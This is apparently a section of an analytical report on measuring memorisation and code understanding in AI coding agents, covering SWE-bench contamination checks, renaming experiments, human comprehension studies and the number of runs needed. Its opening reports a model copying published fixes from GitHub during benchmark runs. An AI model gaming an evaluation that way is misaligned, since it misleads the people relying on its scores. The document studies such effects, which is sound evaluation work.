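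A copied solution may also come from the internet rather than from training. Before *SWE-Bench Pro V2* blocked network access, one leading model copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. An overlap check would flag such copying but would not show whether the agent had remembered the fix or looked it up.

Anthropic uses a more selective version of the overlap check. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, which summarises part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude model compares each repair with the published fix and estimates the probability that the agent had memorised that fix. It looks for verbatim code and distinctive comments, and discounts similarities that any competent solution would have. This should reduce false alarms on short fixes, but the check would still miss an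 agent that remembered only which file to change.

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems and that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held without them. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* points out that Anthropic still reported a score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro without identifying the flagged problems. The check supports Anthropic's comparison of its own two models, but outsiders can't use it to compare Opus 4.7 with a competitor on the remaining problems.

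### Changing what an agent could recognise

SchrodingerRepo, by Chen and colleagues, makes four levels of change. The first rewords the bug report, and a second language model checks that no requirement has been lost. The other three give the project new names, reorder its definitions and rewrite the code near the bug. Agents could take up to 250 actions per task.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
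|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Reworded bug report | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | Not tested |
| New names and paths | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | Not tested |
| Reordered definitions | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | Not tested |
| Rewritten code near the bug | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | Not tested |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |

With all four changes, the solve rate fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek, 8.4 for GPT-5.1, 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini and 14.4 for Gemini. New names and paths alone lowered the rate by 6.0 to 7.4 points for the first three models. Reordering lowered it by at most 3.4 points and rewriting by at most 2.8, and only half of these smaller drops were statistically significant.

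Combining the changes caused a smaller loss than the sum of the separate losses. DeepSeek's separate losses add up to 11.6 points, but it lost no more with all four changes together than with the new names alone. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the sum, losing 11.2 points instead of 12.0.

The comparison between levels is biased towards finding that names are the main cause, because the system replaced names throughout each project but reordered and rewrote code only where the published fix applies. Still, if agents had relied heavily on recognising the faulty lines, rewriting those lines should have lowered their scores by more than 1 to 3 points. The results fit better with agents using familiar names to find the right place in the code.

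Rewording the bug report made almost no difference, which suggests that agents did not depend on its exact wording. This is weak evidence that they were not remembering the code, because the project was still recognisable and the report still described the same bug.

Gemini's larger loss may also reflect its tasks, which were the 300 that showed the strongest signs of memorisation. The loss could come from greater reliance on memory or from a difference between the models. Comparing a single model's results on memorised and unmemorised tasks would separate these explanations.

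The scores are also less precise than they may appear. Chen and colleagues say they averaged results over three differently transformed copies of each task. But all 15 scores for the first three models on changed tasks equal a whole number of tasks out of 500, and 15 averages of three runs would rarely all do that, so the table may show single runs.

### The test on held-out tasks

New names might make a project harder to understand even for an agent that had never seen it. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied all four changes to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of the tasks both before and after the changes.

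The argument compares two losses. Suppose the changes make any task harder by a certain number of points, and also remove an advantage from memory that exists only on SWE-bench Verified. The loss on SWE-bench Verified includes both effects, while the loss on held-out tasks includes only the added difficulty. Subtracting one from the other leaves the value of memory:

(46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 points

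Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Chen and colleagues conclude from the result that their changes remove familiar cues without making the tasks harder to solve.

However, the calculation assumes that added difficulty would cost the same number of points in both collections. This is unlikely when an agent solves nearly half the tasks in one and about a sixth in the other. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its successes. Losing the same share of held-out tasks would cost it only about 4 points:

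| | Original | After all changes | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Held-out tasks, observed | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0 |
| Held-out tasks, if the same share were lost | 17.3% | 13.1% | 4.1 |
| Held-out tasks, if log-odds fell equally | 17.3% | 11.6% | 5.7 |

A rate of 17.27% is 19 tasks out of 110, so these predictions amount to losing four to six tasks. Chance variation could easily mask a loss that small. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 90% interval for the change is about ±8 points. Using the same tasks in both runs should narrow it, but if five tasks went from solved to unsolved and five went the other way, the interval would still be about ±5 points.

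The result on the held-out tasks is compatible both with no added difficulty and with enough added difficulty to explain the whole loss on SWE-bench Verified. It makes an 11-point loss there unlikely, but a loss that large on the held-out tasks would have meant failing 12 of the 19 tasks the agent could solve, which there was little reason to expect.

The faults in the 19 solved tasks may also be unusually easy to find and repair, in which case almost any rewriting of the code would leave the tasks solvable. Chen and colleagues ran the test on only one of their four models.

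Detecting a 4-point loss reliably would take about 900 tasks if an agent attempted each task once in each form and the results were independent. Using the same tasks in both forms and repeating the runs would reduce that number. Testing a stronger agent would also reduce it, because an agent that solved half the original tasks would drop 12 points instead of 4 if it lost 24% of its successes.

### Misleading names and the translation layer

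If the changes did make the tasks harder, the choice of new names could be one reason. Some replacements were reasonable, such as `storage_engine` for the folder holding Django's database code. Others, such as `LedgerSuite` for `QuerySet`, came from the wrong field. In some of the earlier experiments, misleading names did more harm than meaningless ones, even though memory had little to do with the difference.

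The translator between the agent and the project could also cause searches to fail. It translates a new name back to the original only after it has shown that name to the agent. If the agent guesses the name of a related class it has not yet seen, it may search for a name that does not exist in the real project.

Hidden tests create another problem when they require new code to have a particular name. An agent that adds a function to the renamed project will probably match the style of the renamed identifiers, so its repair may work but fail tests that expect a name in the original style. With the original identifiers, the agent would have a better chance of guessing the expected name, whether or not it remembered the fix.

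All these difficulties would also affect the held-out tasks, so a large enough control would reveal them. Researchers could also run the translator with accurate replacements, such as `RecordQuery` for `QuerySet`. If the solve rate recovered, misleading names would be the likelier cause; otherwise, lost familiarity or the translator itself could still be the cause.

### Remembering a fix and knowing a library

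The number of actions agents took is better evidence that familiarity matters than the solve rates on the held-out tasks, because every run contributes to it, not just the few successful ones. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the held-out tasks. We would expect this difference if the agent already knew the projects in SWE-bench Verified and lost that advantage when the names in their code changed.

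This comparison is limited because most of the held-out runs failed and they took more actions to begin with. But within the held-out tasks, the extra work was greater in widely used, long-established projects. The agent could not have remembered the fixes for these tasks, so its knowledge of the projects themselves is a better explanation.

Questions about code provide similar evidence without a fix for the model to remember. Chen and colleagues used 144 questions about the package manager Conan, the web framework Reflex and the video tool Streamlink. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 66.4 when only the names changed and to 65.7 with all four changes. DeepSeek's score hardly changed. The new names may have kept GPT-5.4-mini from using what it knew about the projects, but they could also have lowered its score by being misleading.

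Whether such knowledge should count as a fault depends on the purpose of the test. A company that builds its website with Django would want an agent that knows Django well, but it would learn little from seeing the agent repeat a fix that Django's developers made years ago.

Liang and colleagues treat greater familiarity with some projects as a form of memorisation, because it can make an agent look better at programming in general than it is. The research group Epoch AI raises a related concern, describing SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of simple repairs in a few well-known repositories. An agent's score there may be a good guide to its work on Django but not to its work on a company's private code.

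### New tasks instead of rewritten ones

Researchers can avoid remembered fixes without altering the code by using new tasks. Prathifkumar and colleagues recommend collections such as SWE-rebench that regularly add them. But comparing scores on old and new tasks does not isolate the effect of memory. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the held-out tasks, and some of that 29.5-point gap must come from differences between the tasks and projects. Rewriting the code avoids this problem because the agent faces the same bug and the same tests in both versions.

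Researchers also have to keep collecting new tasks, because a task held out from one model may be in the training data of the next. The three SWE-rebench sets used in these experiments had only 109, 50 and 110 tasks, enough to detect a large difference between agents but not a loss of a few points.

An agent tested on new bugs in Django can still use what it already knows about Django. Tasks from private projects remove most of that advantage too, but outsiders cannot easily check whether those tasks are fair. As a compromise, *SWE Atlas* uses new instructions written by experts, but its reference solutions for reorganising code come from changes that are already public, so a model could still recognise one. The projects' licences make them less likely to appear in commercial training data, though Raghavendra and colleagues accept that this is no guarantee.

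OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because it found less memorisation when it questioned models about the benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. It later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Such tasks would at first have no published fix to remember, but OpenAI had already described writing tasks privately as resource-intensive.

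Repairing a benchmark's faulty tasks does not stop models from remembering solutions. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The benchmark blocks agents from looking up solutions during a run, but its makers acknowledge that the solutions were public before the models were released. The score could therefore include remembered solutions, and a score so close to 100% leaves little room to measure how much they help.

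A model can still use some of what it remembers after a project is renamed. Gemini's remembered fix for Django, replacing `$` with `\Z`, contains no project names, so it would work equally well in a renamed project. A model could also recognise a bug from its described behaviour, recall the idea of the repair, and search for where to apply it. The drop in performance after renaming may therefore understate how much memory helps, although misleading names and translation problems may make memory look more helpful than it is.

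Combining the two methods would separate remembered fixes from knowledge of a library. Researchers could rename identifiers in old and new Django tasks of similar difficulty. The drop in performance on the new tasks would measure the value of knowing Django plus any trouble caused by the new names. A larger drop on the old tasks would suggest that the agent had remembered fixes.

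## What a test of understanding needs

An agent that solves rewritten programs as often as the originals may not understand them, because it may have reached the answers by some other method that still works after the rewriting. A fall in the solve rate doesn't prove that an agent was only matching patterns either, because skilled programmers also rely on names and conventions. A better test would also include small edits that change what a program does, and check whether the agent's answer changes with them.

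### Succeeding without understanding

An agent that can no longer read the name `encrypt` may still guess from the alphabet and `% 26` that the program shifts letters. Because the guess is right, the solve rate does not fall, even if the agent never checked how far each letter moves. Researchers cannot remove every such cue, because a reader can also recognise the lines that perform the computation. An agent may not need to read the code at all if it can run the program, as in three of the capture-the-flag puzzles.

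Training can also make a model's results more consistent. In *SEMREP*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of an open model, QwQ-32B, first to rewrite programs without changing their behaviour and then to edit code on instruction. They trained a second copy only on editing, for the same total number of steps. They then altered the documentation, syntax and layout of a set of editing tasks and measured consistency, the share of tasks on which a model's test results stayed the same. Consistency was 88.9% for the first copy and 75.0% for the second.

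Consistency counts the tasks a model fails in both forms as well as those it solves in both, so a model that failed every task would score 100%. The solve rates on the altered tasks were much closer, at 53.7% and 50.9%. These percentages fit a set of 108 tasks, which would make the gap three tasks.

This training may teach a model to follow what programs do, or only to handle the kinds of rewriting it was trained on. Researchers can tell which by testing the model on kinds of rewriting that the training left out. This is difficult with commercial models because outsiders do not know which rewrites the training included.

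### How programmers read poor names and broken conventions

Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* describes a 1984 experiment on human readers by Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich. They asked experts and novices to fill in a missing line in short programs without telling them what the programs were for. Some programs followed common conventions, such as giving a variable a name that reflects its job, and others broke them. The experts did better overall, but their scores fell more than the novices' when a program broke a convention. They tended to supply the conventional line even where it was wrong. The novices would look like the better readers if they were judged only by how little their scores fell.

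In a later experiment, Détienne had experienced programmers read Pascal code one instruction at a time and say what they expected next. When they saw an integer variable called `I`, they expected it to be a counter and expected a loop to follow. Such expectations save time in ordinary code but cause mistakes in unusual code.

Even blank lines can mislead people reading code. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people with some Python experience to predict the output of short programs. In one program, a loop printed two messages on each pass. Putting two blank lines before the second print statement, which makes no difference in Python, raised the share of people who thought that statement was outside the loop from 15% to 59%. Experience had no clear effect on this mistake.

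Another of their programs called functions named `add_1` and `twice`, which never returned a value, so the variable stayed at 4. Anyone who trusted the names would answer 22, and about half of the participants got the answer wrong. These functions resemble the inert ones in the puzzle experiment, so an agent that is misled by such code may be making a mistake that people commonly make.

Original names are not always a fair baseline either. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes a study by Avidan and Feitelson, using six functions from real software libraries, in which the original names misled readers more than consecutive letters of the alphabet did. Memory can also cause errors in people. The same paper warns that those who recognise a piece of code expect it to behave as usual, and so may misread an altered version.

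The closest human counterpart to the experiments on models is Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*. Their 50 students, whom Le and colleagues later compared with small models, predicted the output of Python and JavaScript functions without running them. Meaningless names lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and misleading ones by 2.4, but these averages hide opposite results in the two languages:

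| Names | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| Meaningless | 21.3% | 52.5% |
| Misleading | 26.2% | 50.0% |

Each percentage comes from about 60 answers on ten functions, so some of the difference is probably chance. Even the "original" version named every function `myFunct`, so the students never saw the most informative name. The small average loss is therefore weak evidence that people can do without names.

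The students also took about a minute longer on rewritten code than on the originals, which took them 140 seconds on average. Correct answers tended to be faster than incorrect ones in most versions, but slower when the names were misleading. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the students who answered correctly had stopped trusting the names and traced the values instead.

In the comparison by Le and colleagues, the functions that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for the four models trained to reason. For these models, the correlations were between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For the other three, they were close to zero. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones (55.6% against 40.5%), and none of the stronger models did. But each percentage is probably based on only about 30 answers, so the students'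 improvement could be luck.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people and models shouldn't ignore names, but should change their minds when a name conflicts with the code. The type of question also matters. In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues reasoned that if a model understands code, removing names should make it worse at describing what a program is for but hardly affect its predictions of what the program returns. Worse descriptions are therefore much weaker evidence of shallow reading than worse predictions.

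### Edits that change the right answer

Most robustness experiments make only changes that an agent should ignore, so an agent that gave the same answer whatever the code did would get a perfect score. A test of understanding also needs small edits that change the program's behaviour and therefore the right answer.

In the cipher function, one such edit doubles the distance that each letter moves:

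```python
result += ALPHABET[(position + 2 * i) % 26]
```

ATTACK now encrypts to AVXGKU instead of AUVDGP. An agent that reads the changed line will decrypt AVXGKU to ATTACK, while one that recognises the familiar cipher and undoes the usual shifts will get AUVDGP. Because the edit is tiny and leaves every name in place, it distinguishes the two agents better than a large rewrite that preserves behaviour.

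Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, used both halves of the test in a collection called CETBench. They showed models two Python programs and asked whether the two always produce the same output. They made the pairs by applying one to five small edits to solutions from programming contests. Each of their seven kinds of edit has a harmless and a harmful form. For example, the harmless form of one edit negates an `if` condition and swaps the branches, while the harmful form only negates the condition. They kept a harmless edit only if the program still passed all its tests, and a harmful one only if at least one test failed.

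These are the results for pairs that were identical before the edits:

| Model | Harmless edits: answered "equivalent" | Harmful edits: answered "different" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 99.5% | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.0% | 30.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 98.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% | 91.8% |

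DeepSeek-Coder answered "equivalent" almost every time, including for every pair with a harmful edit. If the test had included only harmless edits, DeepSeek-Coder would have come first and GPT-5.1 last.

When the two programs solved the same problem by different methods, GPT-5.1 instead tended to answer "different". It rejected 92.6% of the pairs with a harmful edit but accepted only 54.8% of those with harmless edits. It had also rejected about half of the harmful-edit pairs before the harmful edit was added, so part of its apparent success came from this tendency. Oza and colleagues read the explanations that models gave for such pairs and found that, in many of them, the models cited the difference in method and overlooked the harmful edit.

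*Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (Laneve, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in chatbots from early 2025. When shown a mixture of correct and faulty rewrites of small programs, the chatbots rejected about 93% of the faulty ones but accepted only 54% of the correct ones. When every rewrite was correct, they accepted 62%. The mixture seems to have made them more likely to reject correct rewrites, so researchers should use similar numbers of both kinds and report the two scores separately.

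A harmful edit must also be hard to spot without following the program. One edit in CETBench renames a variable in some places but not others, which is easy to see. In a test set without this edit, GPT-4o noticed 75.5% of the harmful edits to identical pairs, down from 81.0%. For programs that used different methods, the share fell from 77.4% to 65.5%.

The smaller models scored much higher after Oza and colleagues trained them on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs. Qwen detected 82.7% of the harmful edits to identical pairs, up from 30.5%, and DeepSeek-Coder detected 89.0%, up from none. The improvement carried over to harder programs and to comparisons between Python and other languages. But the test edits were apparently of the same seven kinds as the training edits, so the models may have learned to check only for those.

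### Recomputing the answer in a whole project

CETBench places the two programs side by side, so a model can look for differences between them, but an agent in a real project sees only one version. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) introduces RepoReason, a test for that situation with 2,492 tasks from seven Python projects. Each task starts from one of the project's own tests, which runs some code and compares the result with an expected value. RepoReason hides the expected value, and the agent has to work it out by reading the project, without running or editing anything.

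A model might have memorized the published value, so another language model first alters the test. It changes the inputs and constants, renames variables and restructures the code, but keeps the same sequence of calls to the project's functions. The researchers then run the altered test to get the new correct answer.

DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus found the right value for 73.2% of the original tests and 61.0% of the altered ones, a fall of 12.2 points. Li and colleagues treat the fall as evidence of memorisation, and report that 10.7% of the tasks went from right to wrong. These figures cannot all describe the same set of tasks, because the score could then have fallen by at most 10.7 points.

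The fall could also have other causes, since the altered tests change the names, structure and values all at once, and some of the new values may be harder to calculate. Testing one version with only new names and another with only new values would help separate these effects.

Some of the failures had little to do with names or memory. In a test from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, an agent built the right network and listed the paths through it, but ignored a setting that limited paths to two steps. Its answer was wrong even though it had understood most of the code.

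Researchers could apply the same idea to repairs by changing a rule elsewhere in the project, such as whether positions start at 0 or 1, and updating the hidden tests to match. If the published fix depended on the old rule, an agent that reproduced the fix from memory would fail, while one that read the surrounding code could still succeed.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An agent may do worse on rewritten code because the rewriting removed surface cues, because the code no longer matches code it memorised, or because the new version takes more work. No experiment so far has varied everything needed to tell these causes apart.

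A test of understanding could start by varying three features of each program. The names could be original, synonyms, meaningless strings, words from an unrelated subject, or words that contradict the code. Inert code could be added or not, and the control flow could be rewritten or not. Testing every combination takes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 versions of each program. Another version would measure the effect of length alone by keeping the original code and adding plain, accurate comments until it was as long as the versions with inert code.

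Each version would have a copy with a small edit that changes the right answer. Half the programs would come from well-known projects, and half would be held-out programs of similar difficulty. Agents would work with two budgets, one several times larger than the other. They could execute code in some runs and only read it in others.

Programmers who did not know the projects would do some of the same tasks, with short and long time limits in place of the two budgets. Because people remember what they have read, each person would see only one version of each program, as in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

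The three explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | Lost surface cues | Lost memory | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names only | Loss, especially with contradictory names | Loss on familiar code, even with synonyms | Little loss in short programs |
| Inert code, original names | Little loss while the names still guide the agent | Loss if the code is no longer recognisable | Loss that grows with the analysis required |
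| Plain comments of equal length | Little loss | Little loss | Loss only if length uses up the budget |
| Familiar and held-out code | Similar losses | Loss mainly on familiar code | Similar losses |
| Larger budget | Little recovery | Partial recovery | Nearly full recovery |
| Edit that changes the answer | The answer the names suggest | The answer to the original program | The right answer, if the budget allows |
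| Human readers | Misled less than the agent by false names | Smaller losses than the agent on familiar code | Slower on the same versions as the agent |

No single row is enough. A larger budget may help an agent that can no longer recall a fix, because working it out takes more tokens, but it may also help an agent that only had more code to analyse. The held-out programs separate those two cases. Several causes may also operate at once, for instance if an agent recognises famous projects and relies on names everywhere else.

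An agent would give strong evidence of understanding if, with a generous budget, it solved every version of held-out programs equally well and also gave the new answer when an edit changed a program's behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if the agent did this without running the code.

### How many runs it takes

Agents behave partly at random, so small drops in success rate take many runs to detect. Suppose researchers can do R runs in total on rewritten versions of one task. If they make N variants and run the agent K times on each, then R = N × K. Let p be the agent's chance of success on a given variant. Some variants are harder than others, and σ² is the variance of p between variants. Results also vary between runs on the same variant, and ν, the average of p(1 − p) over the variants, measures this variation.

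The average result of K runs on a random variant has a variance of σ² + ν/K. Averaging over N variants divides this by N, which gives the formula that Mahmud and colleagues used to plan their experiment:

variance of the estimated solve rate = (Kσ² + ν) / R

For a fixed number of runs, the variance is smallest when the agent runs once on each variant (K = 1). Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success on half of the variants and a 70% chance on the rest. Then σ² is 0.01 and ν is 0.15. With 20 runs, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) is 8.9 points for 20 variants with one run each, 10.0 points for four variants with five runs each, and 13.2 points for a single variant with 20 runs.

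Running each variant once cannot show whether all the variants are slightly harder than the original or a few are much harder, because both produce the same mixture of successes and failures. Researchers who want to find the most damaging rewrites need to run some of them more than once.

To compare two solve rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs needed in each condition is approximately

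n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 runs each on the original and rewritten code. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 runs on each. An equivalence test with a margin of 3 points needs roughly 3,000 runs per condition, even if the true difference is zero.

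Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces these numbers, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Suppose that out of every ten tasks, an agent always solves seven, never solves one, and solves the other two half the time. Its solve rate is 80%, but only the two uncertain tasks add noise, so the average of p(1 − p) is 0.05 instead of 0.16. If rewriting lowers its chance on those two tasks from 50% to 35%, the overall rate falls to 77% and the average becomes about 0.046. The formula then gives about 830 runs per condition.

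That is enough to show that these tasks became harder. To draw a conclusion about other tasks, researchers must also allow for the loss varying from task to task. In this example, they would need 20 runs per condition on each of about 73 tasks, or about 1,460 runs per condition in total. With one run per condition on each task, about 860 tasks would be enough. Adding tasks therefore requires fewer runs than repeating the same ones, if enough good tasks exist.

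Showing that two changes together lower the solve rate by 3 points more than the sum of their separate losses takes about four times as many runs in total as showing that one change lowers it by 3 points. The interaction estimate needs more runs because it combines four solve rates instead of two, and each rate is based on a quarter of the runs instead of half.

Edits that change the right answer can take far fewer runs to test, because an agent that relies on cues or memory should often fail on them. If such an agent solved 80% of the original programs but only 40% of the edited ones, about 20 runs per condition would probably be enough to detect the drop.
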